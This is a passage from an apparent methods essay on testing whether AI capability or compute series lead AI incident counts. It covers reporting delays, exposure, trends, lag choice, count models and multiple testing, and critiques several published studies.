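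They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic and Mitigated", based on the level and recent trend of each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The failure is partly due to sparse data. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the DMV series was never in that phase, so the two could not have agreed in those months.

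The length of the comparison is unclear. Abraham and colleagues give it as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. Their calculations seem to use 85, since an agreement of 15.3% matches 13 months out of 85 but no whole number out of 74. Starting in January 2019, 85 months would run to January 2026, eleven months past the end of the AIID data. Because their procedure enters a zero for any month without incidents, the AIID series could contain eleven zeros that are really missing data. If so, the correlation of 0.123 is wrong by an unknown amount. If it is still about right, it is not significant with either length, because the 5% threshold is about 0.21 for 85 months and 0.23 for 74.

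One event shows how a news-based count can mislead. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID series did not show this fall. It rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in media coverage, though the rise was not significant. A statistical search for abrupt changes found five in the DMV series and three in the AIID series, and only two dates matched.

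The study is good evidence against using AIID counts as a substitute for the number of collisions. It is weaker evidence about how well the AIID covers serious accidents. The DMV collects reports of minor scrapes in one state, while the AIID also covers other places and includes events that are not collisions, such as a complaint about how Tesla advertised its driver-assistance system. Even if both series were accurate, they could have a low correlation because they measure such different things.

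### Reporting delay

The average delay between a self-driving incident and its report was 170 days, or almost two quarters.

Suppose a new capability appears in the first quarter and causes harm immediately, but every harm takes exactly 170 days to reach the news. Reports of incidents from January 12 to March 31 then appear in the third quarter. If the analyst dates incidents by report, 88% of them seem to come two quarters after the capability, although they happened in the same quarter. A VAR with two lags would probably find significant precedence, but the estimated lead would come from the reporting delay.

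Real delays vary much more. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 on the log scale. This gives a median delay of e^2.84, or about 17 days. The average is much higher, at 170 days, because some reports come years later. Under the fitted curve, about 74% of incidents from the first day of a quarter would have a report by the end of that quarter, and 12% would still have none after a year. Most of a surge would then be counted in the right quarter, and the rest would be spread over later ones. These late reports can still create a false lead, but a weaker one than the average delay suggests.

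Abraham and colleagues consider the AIID's two-month lag behind the DMV consistent with slow reporting, but slow reporting cannot explain the lag if the comparison used incident dates. It may have, because an appendix describes a monthly series that has the same maximum of four incidents and uses incident dates. In that case chance is a likelier explanation, since the two-month lag was the best result among 13 lags. The choice of date can also reverse a trend. Self-driving incidents became more frequent over the decade when counted by incident date, and less frequent when counted by report date.

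Reporting delays also change over time. In the same paper's data on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years, but after 2021 the median was one day. Faster reporting creates a temporary surge. For example, 10 incidents might happen every month, each reported six months later, until reporting becomes immediate in January. From January to June, reports would cover both new incidents and those from the previous July to December, so the series would rise to 20 a month, then fall back to 10 in July. A major model released the previous autumn would seem to have caused the doubling.

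Editors may take still longer to add an incident to the database. Of the first 100 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, only 28 took place in those months. Another 29 were from earlier in 2026, 40 were from previous years, and 3 had no date. One of the older incidents was a wrongful arrest in June 2021 after an allegedly false facial recognition match. A series based on entry dates would therefore be close to useless for a precedence test. However, editors number incidents as they add them, and Atherton gives the range of numbers for each period, so an analyst can work out roughly which incidents a forecaster could have seen at a given time. At the end of January 2026, for example, the database stopped at Incident 1361.

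For the question of what causes what, analysts should date incidents by when they happened. This removes the shift in older data but leaves recent months too low, because some of their incidents have not yet come to light. The standard correction, called nowcasting, comes from the surveillance of diseases:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this time

If 25% of incidents normally reach the database within a month, and it has three from last month, the estimated total for that month is 3 / 0.25 = 12. A month later, the share might be 60%, and if the database then had seven incidents from the same month, the estimate would still be about 12.

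The correction is crude for the latest months. One additional report in the first month would raise the estimate from 12 to 16. Abraham and colleagues therefore capped the multiplier for each month's deepfake count at five and corrected only the last four months. Normally, 97.7% of incidents have a report within four months.

Recent incidents also bias estimates of the normal share. An incident from last month can be in the data only if its delay was under a month, so recent incidents always seem to have short delays. An analyst who includes them will conclude that reporting has become faster and will correct too little. Using only incidents that are at least a year or two old avoids this, but their delays may not represent current reporting. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays as a problem for future work.

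### Dividing by exposure

Putting more cars on the road leads to more collisions even if each car is as safe as before. To find out whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, an analyst divides the number of incidents by exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could occur. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while the number of users doubles, the rate per user falls by 25%.

For self-driving cars, exposure is miles driven. Abraham and colleagues use DMV mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count hardly changed, while the rate fell slightly, by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, not greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are compatible with this, but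 the fall has a p-value of 0.274, so a constant rate could easily have produced it. The miles are also only Californian, while the incidents come from other places too, so a company that expanded in Arizona could raise the apparent incident rate per Californian mile.

Whether to divide the incident count by the number of users depends on the purpose of the analysis. A new model may attract more users, who then have more incidents between them, and dividing removes this path from capability to harm. That suits a study of how dangerous each use is, but a regulator who must prepare for the total number of incidents should keep the raw count and add the number of users to the VAR as a separate series. A later section discusses how usage and publicity can act as common drivers.

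For most AI harms, nobody publishes a figure like miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement first, then a combination of partial sources, such as census data and surveys of how many people scammers contact, and then a range from experts. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The deepfake study by Abraham and colleagues shows how much can depend on a substitute for exposure. They analyzed 296 incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. Since nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can mark a program with a star, and the researchers added up the stars, letting each lose half its value every 24 months. For media attention they used Google searches for "deepfake". Their regression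 was

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure)

where t is time. Exposure has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling it doubles the expected number of incidents. The researchers subtracted the logarithm of the expected number from that of the actual number and searched the remainder for abrupt changes.

They found a lasting rise that began in March 2022, although the raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023. They take this as a sign that the risk had shifted a year before it became visible, and say the date coincides with the mainstream release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. This explanation conflicts with their appendix, which calls Roop "the tool that triggered the 2023 viral explosion". A program that took off in 2023 cannot explain a rise that began in March 2022, and fits the later surge in the raw count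 much better.

The break date is also unstable. The search method penalizes each additional break, and lowering the penalty puts the start of the high period in January 2023. When the researchers varied how quickly the stars lose value, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. Before the break there were only 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, so a few cases can shift the date. Abraham and colleagues rightly emphasize that every version shows a change from a low level to a high one. But a precedence test depends on when the change came, and these dates span 16 months. A model released in the summer of 2022 would come before the rise in deepfake incidents in one version and after it in another.

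GitHub stars are also a flawed measure of exposure because people star a program partly for how well it works, so the total also reflects how good the technology has become. From February to September 2025 the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data, yet the rate adjusted for stars was close to its long-run average because the stars had increased so much. If an analyst tested whether capability leads this adjusted series, a form of capability would be on both sides of the equation. Better programs would attract more stars and so lower the adjusted rate, which could make progress in deepfake technology appear to make deepfakes less dangerous.

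## Running the test on short, fast-growing series

The F test assumes a reasonably long sample of stationary series, whose mean, variance and dependence on their own past do not change over time. AI series meet neither condition, because they grow quickly and the period from GPT-4's release to June 2026 has only 14 quarters. Before trusting a p-value, an analyst has to deal with the trends, choose the number of lags, use a model suited to count data, and check for breaks and measurement problems.

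### Why unrelated trends look related

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated random walks. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series wanders without returning to an average. They regressed one walk of 50 values on another, unrelated one, and repeated this 100 times. A test at the 5% level should have found a relationship about 5 times, but it did so 76 times. With five unrelated walks as predictors, it did so 96 times.

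Neighbouring values of a random walk are almost the same, so 50 of them hold much less information than 50 independent observations. If two walks each make one long climb, they match for dozens of periods, and the usual formula treats every period as independent evidence. Granger and Newbold calculated that a t statistic would have to reach about 11.2, not the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level. Longer samples make the problem worse because the t and F statistics keep growing with sample length, as Giles (2015) explains in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*.

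A precedence test is less exposed than these regressions because it includes Y's own past, which absorbs much of the trend, but it can still mislead. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, studied the test on levels, meaning series not converted into changes. They found that the test statistic often does not follow its usual distribution, and that the correct distribution can depend on unknown features of the data. An analyst therefore can't simply look up the 5% threshold in a table.

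Autocorrelated residuals, where one period's error resembles the last one's, are a warning that the equation is wrong. Granger and Newbold checked for them with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 if neighbouring errors are unrelated and near 0 if they are almost identical. It averaged 0.32 for the pairs of random walks. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. The regression explained 99% of the variance in levels, with a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59, but none of the variance in yearly changes. The statistic is unreliable when the predictors include past values of Y, as they do in a precedence test, so that test needs a different check, such as the Lagrange multiplier test for autocorrelation.

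### Differencing, cointegration and the extra lag

Compute, time horizons and large incident counts grow by percentages, so it helps to take their logarithms first. The simplest way to treat the remaining trend is then differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period. When Granger and Newbold differenced their pairs of random walks, the share of false findings fell from 76% to 8%.

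Differencing works less well on noisy series. Granger and Newbold also tried random walks with added noise, a fair description of a capability index with uncertain scores. After differencing, 7 to 13% of tests still showed a false relationship. One round of differencing may also not be enough if growth accelerates. METR's older and newer doubling times, 7 and 3.6 months, imply that the average quarterly change in the log time horizon rose from 0.43 to 0.83 doublings.

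Differencing also discards any long-run tie between the levels of two series. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. For example, the logarithm of incidents and the capability index might both wander, while the gap between the logarithm and 0.03 times the index keeps returning to the same value. Whenever the gap widens, at least one of the series has to move to close it, so cointegrated series must have precedence in at least one direction. Estima, which makes the econometrics program RATS, warns that a VAR in differences is misspecified for such series because it leaves out the gap.

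An error-correction model keeps the gap between the series by adding its last value to a VAR in differences. This assumes that the series are cointegrated and that their relation stayed the same throughout the sample. Tests for cointegration need long samples, and 14 quarters, or even 38, are unlikely to be enough. Toda and Phillips also found problems with precedence tests in error-correction models.

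Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, offer a way to test the levels without knowing whether they are cointegrated. Giles (2011), in *Testing for Granger Causality*, sets out the procedure, which in brief is:

1. Find how many times each series needs differencing to become stationary, and call the largest number m. It is usually 1.
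2. Fit a VAR to the levels with p lags, and raise p until the residuals show no autocorrelation.
3. Fit the VAR again with p + m lags.
4. Test whether the first p lags of X are jointly zero, and leave the extra lags out of the test.

With the extra lag in the equation, a test of the other lags is equivalent to a test on changes in X, which has a standard distribution in large samples. Giles applies the method to monthly prices of Arabica and Robusta coffee. The usual criteria suggested three lags, but he needed six to remove the autocorrelation, and added a seventh that he did not test. Past Arabica prices helped predict Robusta prices, significantly at the 10% level and almost at the 5% level, but past Robusta prices did not significantly help predict Arabica prices.

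The method assumes that m is correct and no larger than the true number of lags, and that the sample is large. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test* raises the more basic objection that a test of precedence has to include all the lags of X, because an untested lag can capture the effect of the others. In its simulation, Y closes 2.5% of its gap to X in each period. With 500 observations, the Toda–Yamamoto test detected this about 10% of the time, while the ordinary test detected it about 80% of the time. The true distribution of the ordinary statistic was also not far from the usual F in this case.

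The simulation covers only one kind of link, and Estima grants that the Toda–Yamamoto test works when recent changes in X affect Y. But it is quite plausible that incidents adjust slowly to the level of capability, and the test could easily miss this. A significant result is therefore more informative than a nonsignificant one.

Giles advises against differencing for a precedence test, while Granger and Newbold suggest building models both with levels and with changes and interpreting the results together. For AI series, it seems best to run the test on levels with the extra lag and again on changes. A lead that appears only in levels may come from the trends or from a real long-run relationship, and short series will rarely have enough data to distinguish the two.

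### Choosing the number of lags

Too few lags leave autocorrelation in the residuals and may miss a slow effect, but too many use up the data. In the first section's invented example, with 31 degrees of freedom, past capability had to explain about 18% of the variance that past incidents left unexplained (1 − 0.05^(2/31)) to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst adds two lags each of three control series, such as funding, users and news coverage, the test loses six more degrees of freedom and the required share rises to 1 − 0.05^(2/25), or about 21%.

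Each extra lag reduces the degrees of freedom by three, because it adds two coefficients and removes one usable quarter. The table shows this effect for series of 38 and 14 quarters, without control series.

| Lags of each series | Degrees of freedom, 38 quarters | Share to explain | Degrees of freedom, 14 quarters | Share to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 11% | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 31 | 18% | 7 | 58% |
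| 3 | 28 | 24% | 4 | 83% |
| 4 | 25 | 31% | 1 | 99.9% |

With only 14 quarters, a test with more than one lag would detect only an extraordinarily strong lead. The Toda–Yamamoto method leaves even fewer degrees of freedom because it adds an extra lag of every series, including the controls. Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023), in *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs*, prove that only the variables of interest need the extra lag. With 38 quarters, two tested lags and three control series, adding it only to capability and incidents leaves 22 degrees of freedom instead of 19.

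Analysts usually choose the lag length with an information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against a penalty for each coefficient. The penalty per coefficient is 2 under the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of observations under the Bayesian criterion (BIC), or 3.6 for 36 quarters. If the second lags of capability and incidents have no predictive value, AIC will still add them to the incident equation about 18% of the time in a sample of this size, and BIC about 5%.

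Bruns and Stern's *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing* found in simulations that information criteria tend to choose too many lags in small samples, and that the resulting models tend to produce false findings of precedence. This is probably because a chance correlation that leads the criterion to include an extra lag of X also makes the test more likely to give a significant result. *Meta-Granger causality testing* describes this pattern as a tendency of AIC in particular.

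Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues, in *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, propose running the precedence test at every candidate lag length and choosing the one with the lowest p-value. They argue that this needs no correction for multiple tests, since a correction would not change which lag has the lowest p-value. They are right about the choice of lag, but the p-value at that lag is the smallest of several and therefore too low. They call the method a heuristic without a grounded way to control false positives.

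It is safer to fix the lag length in advance, based on what is known about the process. If most incidents reach the database within two quarters, two lags are a reasonable choice. The analyst can also report the results for one and three lags. A lead that is significant only with two lags is weak evidence, unless there is a reason to expect an effect after exactly two quarters.

In a VAR with three or more series, precedence also depends on how far ahead one forecasts, as Judith Giles explains in *Testing for Two-step Granger Noncausality in Trivariate VAR Models*. Suppose compute affects capability a quarter later, and capability affects incidents a quarter after that. Past compute then adds nothing to a one-quarter-ahead forecast of incidents that already uses past capability, but it improves the two-quarter-ahead forecast. An analyst who tested only the one-quarter forecast would wrongly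 conclude that compute gives no early signal of incidents.

### Incident counts with many zeros

Ordinary regression suits a series such as the AIID's total, which now adds dozens of incidents per quarter, but not counts of rare kinds of incident. The AIID's self-driving data, for example, have no incidents in 57% of months. A straight line fitted to such data can predict negative counts, and taking logarithms fails because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The errors also vary more in a month with an expected count of 4 than in one with an expected count of 0.2.

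A Poisson regression avoids these problems by modelling the expected count:

log(expected incidentsₜ) = a + b₁ log(1 + Yₜ₋₁) + b₂ log(1 + Yₜ₋₂) + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂

If c₁ is 0.02, an extra point of capability last month raises the expected number of incidents by about 2%. The analyst fits the equation with and without the two capability terms and doubles the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each model makes the data. In a large sample, a result above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. This test also comes closer than the F test to Chamberlain's definition of precedence, which concerns the probabilities of different counts. But if capability and incidents both rise throughout the sample, the equation still needs a time trend, or it must use changes in capability instead of its level.

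A series with many zeros does not necessarily need a more elaborate model. The self-driving data average 0.59 incidents a month. A Poisson distribution with that constant rate would give zeros in e^(−0.59), or about 56%, of months, which is almost exactly the share in the data.

Clusters are a bigger problem, because a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the count equals its mean, and one editor's search or one widely reported event can add many incidents at once. If the variance is three times the mean, the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.7, and a test of one added term that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 26% of the time. To check for this, the analyst divides each squared error by the expected count, adds up the results and divides by the degrees of freedom. The result should be close to 1. If it is much larger, a negative binomial model is a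 better choice because it estimates the extra variance from the data.

### Breaks

One coincidence can produce a highly significant lead. Suppose the incident equation misses by 5 in each of 35 quarters and by 30 in the remaining one, when companies disclosed a backlog of old incidents. The 35 ordinary quarters add 875 to the sum of squared errors, and the unusual one adds 900. If capability made its only large jump in the quarter before the disclosures, adding past capability to the equation could remove nearly all of the 900. The F statistic would be about 16, with a p-value of about 2 in 100,000, even though the evidence is a single pair of events.

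The p-value is so small because the test assumes that errors as large as 30 do not occur by chance. To guard against a false lead produced by one such error, the analyst can leave out each quarter in turn and check whether the lead remains. Known breaks, such as the OECD monitor's change of software in November 2024, should each have their own variable in the incident equation.

Breaks also distort the tests for trends. Giles, replying to a reader whose short sample included the financial crisis, explained that the standard test tends to misclassify a series with a break as a random walk, especially in a small sample. He recommended the Toda–Yamamoto method with a variable for the break. *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* shows that a version of the extra-lag test stays valid even if the predictor's mean shifts, which is useful for a capability index that jumps when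 a new kind of model appears.

If the relation between the series changes, adding a variable for a new level is not enough. *Statistical Inference in Possibly Integrated/Cointegrated Vector Autoregressions* (Kurozumi and Dashtseren, 2011) develops a test for several such changes that works with or without trends. But short AI series leave few observations between breaks. With two lags, splitting 38 quarters into halves leaves 12 degrees of freedom in each, so past capability would have to explain 39% of the remaining variance in a half to be significant there.

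### Noise, averaging and seasonal adjustment

Measurement noise can hide a lead or create a false one. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2018) prove in *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling* that noise in the series to be predicted can generally create precedence where there was none, unless the two true series are independent. Noise in the predictor alone cannot have this effect.

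Estimates of training compute are an example. Suppose that compute affects capability one quarter later, and capability has no effect on compute. Past capability would add nothing to a forecast of compute if the data were perfect, but it improves the forecast when the compute estimates are noisy, because it carries information about true compute that the estimates miss. An analyst could then conclude that better models bring in money for more compute, when past capability helps the forecast only because of the noise.

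The effect can be small even with a lot of noise. Suppose true compute, measured as a deviation from its trend, has a variance of 1 and keeps 80% of its value from one quarter to the next. Suppose also that the noise in the compute estimate has a variance of 1, and that capability exactly equals the previous quarter's true compute. The best forecast of the compute estimate from its own past then has an error variance of 1.60. Adding past capability lowers this to 1.53, a 4% improvement, far below the 18% that a test with 31 degrees of freedom requires. This agrees with Anderson and colleagues' finding that a little noise causes only a little distortion.

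Noise in the incident count is therefore the greater danger when testing whether capability leads incidents. Noise in the capability index mostly makes a real lead harder to detect. Both conclusions assume that the errors in the two series are independent of the true values and of each other. This may not hold if publicity around a new model leads people to test it more thoroughly and report more incidents.

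Quarterly figures can make one series appear to lead another if the analyst measures the first at the end of each quarter and the second over the whole quarter. Suppose a model released on March 1 immediately raises incidents from 10 to 16 a month. The capability record at the end of March includes the whole jump, but incidents total 30 in the last quarter of the previous year, 36 in the first quarter and 48 in the second. Two-thirds of the rise in incidents therefore appears a quarter after the jump in capability, although there was no delay. Averaging the capability record over the three months of each quarter removes this false lead, because one-third of the rise in capability then also appears in the first quarter and two-thirds in the second.

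Even with matched periods, sparse sampling can make one series appear to lead another. Granger warned of this, and Anderson and colleagues confirm it with an example. If monthly data are available, it is worth checking whether a quarterly lead also appears there at a consistent delay.

Seasonal adjustment and smoothing are filters, which replace each value with a combination of several. Anderson and colleagues show that if X does not precede Y before filtering, it will not do so afterwards, as long as the filtered Y depends only on present and past values of Y and the filter satisfies some technical conditions. Many standard methods of seasonal adjustment don't meet the first condition, because they average over later months as well as earlier ones. For example, a centred three-month average of capability starts to rise a month before a new model comes out. If incidents rise in the month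 of the release, smoothed capability will seem to lead them. Smoothing incidents instead can hide a real one-month lead of capability over incidents.

Precedence can also appear between unrelated series if the analyst mixes past values of one into the other. For example, an analyst might divide this quarter's incidents by last quarter's number of users, then test whether past user numbers predict this incident rate. Part of the result would come from the division itself. To handle seasonal patterns, it is safer to use unadjusted data and add an indicator variable for each of three quarters of the year, which uses three degrees of freedom.

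### p-values from small samples and many tests

Even after the trends are dealt with, the usual thresholds are only approximate. Giles prefers a chi-square version of the test because the F distribution is not exact when past values of Y are among the predictors. But the chi-square threshold is more lenient in small samples. With two added terms and 7 degrees of freedom, an F of 3.0 is significant at the 5% level under the chi-square version, but its p-value under the F distribution is 11%.

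Dufour and Jouini (2006) found in *Finite-sample simulation-based inference in VAR models with application to Granger causality testing* that tests with standard thresholds can produce far too many false positives. They simulate the threshold instead. The analyst fits the VAR without capability in the incident equation, uses it to generate, say, 999 artificial datasets, and runs the test on each. If 39 of them give a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data, the p-value is (39 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.04.

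This simple version, a form of bootstrap, still gave too many false positives in Dufour and Jouini's experiments, because the simulated histories depend on coefficients estimated from the same small sample. They therefore repeat the simulation for many possible values of the coefficients and keep the largest p-value. This controls false positives whether or not the series have trends. The method still requires the right number of lags and the right distribution for the errors. It also takes a lot of computing, but that is hardly an obstacle with a few dozen observations.

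None of these corrections accounts for the number of tests. Capability, compute and incidents form six directed pairs, since each series could lead either of the others. EViews's guide page *Granger Causality* explains that the program tests all possible pairs in a group of series. With four lag lengths, the analyst has 24 tests. If the tests were independent and no series led any other, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be

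1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

or 71%. The tests are not independent, because they use the same data. If the four lag lengths always gave the same answer and the six pairs were independent, the chance would be 26%, still about five times the nominal rate. Trying several capability indexes or incident databases would raise it again.

To bring the overall chance of a false positive down to 5% for 24 independent tests, each test would need a significance threshold of about 0.2%. In the example with 31 degrees of freedom, past capability would then have to explain 33% of the remaining variance instead of 18%. It is better to choose one pair, one lag length and one version of each series before looking at the results, and to treat the other tests as exploration.

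### What a non-significant result means

A test can fail to find a lead because there is none or because the sample is too small. Suppose past capability accounts for 10% of the variance in incidents that past incidents leave unexplained. With 38 quarters and two lags, the test would detect this lead only about 35% of the time. Adding three control series lowers that to about 30%. With 14 quarters and no controls, it is about 11%, not much more than the 5% rate of false positives. To detect such a lead 80% of the time, the analyst would need about 90 quarters, or more than 22 years of data.

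A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against a lead. Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that capability leads incidents by this amount and that it doesn't lead them at all. A non-significant result from 38 quarters lowers the probability of a lead from 50% to about 41%, and one from 14 quarters lowers it to about 48%.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true share is 10% and only an estimate of 18% or more is significant, every significant estimate is at least 1.8 times the true share. A regulator who relied on such an estimate would expect much better warnings than the series could give.

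A report of a precedence test on AI data should disclose:

- the source and download date of each series, the definition of an incident, and whether the analyst dated incidents by when they happened or by when someone reported them;
- the number of usable periods, coefficients and degrees of freedom;
- every transformation, including logarithms, differencing, averaging and seasonal adjustment, and whether any of them uses later values;
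- the results in levels and in changes, with the number of extra lags;
- how the analyst chose the lag length, and the results for neighbouring lengths;
- the type of model used for the counts, and whether their variance exceeds what it assumes;
- the tests for autocorrelation in the residuals;
- the breaks allowed for, and the result without the most influential quarter;
- all the pairs, indexes, databases and lag lengths tried, including those that showed nothing;
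- the method behind the p-value, the signs of the coefficients, and the improvement in forecasts with its margin of error;
- the smallest lead that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which for 38 quarters, two lags and no control series is one that explains about 24% of the remaining variance.

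## What published tests on AI series have found

No published study appears to have tested whether AI capability or training compute has Granger precedence over AI incidents. The large studies of incident databases that Sidhu and colleagues review cover recurring kinds of harm, developers' mistaken assumptions about risk, and how organizations respond to incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects incidents and hazards from the OECD monitor's records for January 2018 to October 2024. The monitoring model of Abraham and colleagues uses incident reports, exposure, reporting delays and Google searches, but no measure of capability or compute.

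*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how much older models help people do something harmful, regress the results on those models' benchmark scores, and use the equation to estimate the danger of a new model from its scores alone. This would reduce the need for trials with human subjects, which can take months. But the equation would predict how much help people get in an experiment, not how many incidents happen outside it. According to the paper, the benchmarks that indicate biological risks may also differ from those that indicate cyberattack risks, which is a reason to doubt that one capability index could indicate both.

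Researchers in other fields have run Granger tests on AI series. For example, *Role of AI Innovation, Clean Energy and Digital Economy towards Net Zero* (2025) applies them to AI innovation and carbon emissions in the United States. Five other studies are more relevant to early warning, and one of them tries to predict recorded incidents.

### Recorded incidents in ten countries

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, asks whether AI failures become less visible when governments move services online, because efficient digital administration might settle complaints before they reach the press. The data cover ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is 1 if the AIID has any incident for a country in a given year, and 0 otherwise. The main predictor is the country's score one year earlier on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The regression gives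 each country its own baseline and includes a common time trend.

The coefficient is −1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a country that raised its score by 0.1 would be about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident the next year. This is significant only at the 10% level. A second version, a logit model that uses only the six countries whose outcome changes over time, gives a coefficient of −6.337 (standard error 3.190), which Niu marks as significant at the 5% level. With so few countries, a t distribution with five degrees of freedom is probably more appropriate than the normal distribution, and it gives a p-value of about 0.10. The index is published only every two years, so the 80 observations in the main regression contain only about 40 separately measured values.

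Niu's analysis does not test precedence, because it does not include past incidents as a predictor. A country's AI talent, measured as the share of its workforce with AI skills on LinkedIn, would be a more relevant predictor than online services because it reflects the size of the country's AI sector. The abstract describes the result as holding the growth of that sector constant, but in the main results talent appears only as the outcome of a separate regression on education. Niu therefore does not estimate whether growth in the AI sector comes before a rise in recorded incidents.

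The outcome is also a poor measure of the amount of harm, because a country with one incident in a year gets the same value as a country with fifty. The AIID's coverage is also uneven. In an appendix, coordinated market economies (a group that usually includes Germany and Japan) are 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident than liberal market economies, which are mostly English-speaking. The database relies on English-language media, and that alone could produce such a gap.

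Niu grants that a country with a clean record may be safer or may only have less visible failures. Niu's examples include Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme in Australia that harmed welfare recipients for a long time before it drew much public attention. The same ambiguity would affect a test of capability against incidents.

### Research papers and training compute

The fullest Granger test on AI data includes training compute, but as the series to be predicted. Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, tests whether a surge of research papers on a topic comes before a surge in compute. He took 20,000 papers from arXiv and 10,000 US patent records, used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the documents into eight topics. For compute, he used the largest training run in Epoch AI's database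 in each quarter from 2016 to 2026. He converted both series to changes in logarithms and ran the standard F test with two lags for each topic.

None of the eight topics significantly predicted compute. The F statistics range from 0.21 for large language models (p = 0.81) to 2.02 for data engineering (p = 0.14). Bin Ramli writes that this "confirms" that paper counts alone do not predict jumps in compute.

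That claim is too strong for any single topic. His paper is dated September 2026, so he had at most 43 quarters of data. Differencing and two lags reduce them to 40, and estimating five coefficients leaves 35 degrees of freedom. To be significant at the 5% level, papers on a topic would have to explain about 16% of the variance in compute growth that past compute growth doesn't explain. If the true share were 10%, the test would detect it only about 40% of the time. Papers on data engineering did explain about 10% in this sample, which was not statistically significant.

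Together, the eight results make it unlikely that papers in general have a sizable lead of one or two quarters over compute. The F statistics average 0.84. They would be expected to average a little over 3 if papers on every topic explained 10% of the remaining variance, and 1.06 if papers had no predictive value. The eight results are not independent, because all the topics share one compute series.

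Research papers could still lead compute by more than two quarters. With two lags, papers from January to March can help predict only the compute of models released between April and September, but a company that needs a new data center may take much longer to respond to research.

The paper counts are also noisy. If the 20,000 papers were spread evenly, each topic would have about 58 per quarter, and chance alone would typically move such a count by 13%. The counts jump in 2026, which Bin Ramli attributes to how the source dataset was indexed. The compute series is noisy too, because he uses the largest run of each quarter instead of the largest so far. The series falls whenever a quarter has no very large model and rebounds when the next one appears.

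### Patents as a leading series

Bin Ramli also reports that patents lead papers by 10 to 32 quarters (2.5 to 8 years), depending on the topic. This would be surprising, since companies usually patent an application of research after the research exists. He got these figures by shifting the patent counts against the paper counts by up to 40 quarters in each direction and keeping the shift with the highest correlation.

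The patent data cover only 40 quarters, from 2016 to 2025. At a shift of 32 quarters, only 11 pairs of quarters remain, comparing patents from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018 with papers from 2024 to the third quarter of 2026. Problems in both series favor a long patent lead. Patent applications take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, so recent filings are scarce, while the indexing change inflates the number of recent papers. Patents would therefore seem to peak early and papers late even if the two had grown together. Bin Ramli tried 81 shifts and reports no significance test for the best-fitting ones. He limits the finding to "this specific streaming sample", and it should not count as evidence that patents give early warning of anything.

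Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, give patents a better test because they evaluate forecasts out of sample. They test whether the publication of AI patents helps predict public interest in AI, using monthly counts of US patent documents in eight AI fields and an index of American Google searches for 20 AI terms, from January 2014 to December 2023. They date patents by publication instead of filing, so a forecaster could have seen them at the time. They fit their models to data through 2022, then forecast each month of 2023.

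The best model had a typical error of 0.295 on the search index. Without the patent counts, the error rose by about 7%, to 0.316. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.033 to 0.052, so the patent counts may have made no difference or even made the forecasts worse. An ordinary linear model with patents did worse than a forecast based only on the previous month's searches (0.343 against 0.320). Any lead of patents over public interest therefore seems small, and the test covers only 12 months. It is also not quite a real-time test, because the search terms include "ChatGPT" and "generative AI", which few people would have thought to track in 2014.

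In the opposite direction, adding search interest to a model of patent counts increased its error from 532 to 673. This is unsurprising, because companies file applications long before the patent office publishes them, and this month's searches can hardly affect next month's publications.

Rafe and Das emphasize that their model found the same one-way pattern from patents to searches with five random starting points, two definitions of an AI patent and four time windows. Much of this stability comes from the design. The chosen version of the model switches off the links from searches to patents and uses half of the possible links from patents to searches, the maximum allowed. When they also removed the links from patents to searches, the error on the search index stayed at 0.295, because a separate part of the model produces most of the forecast.

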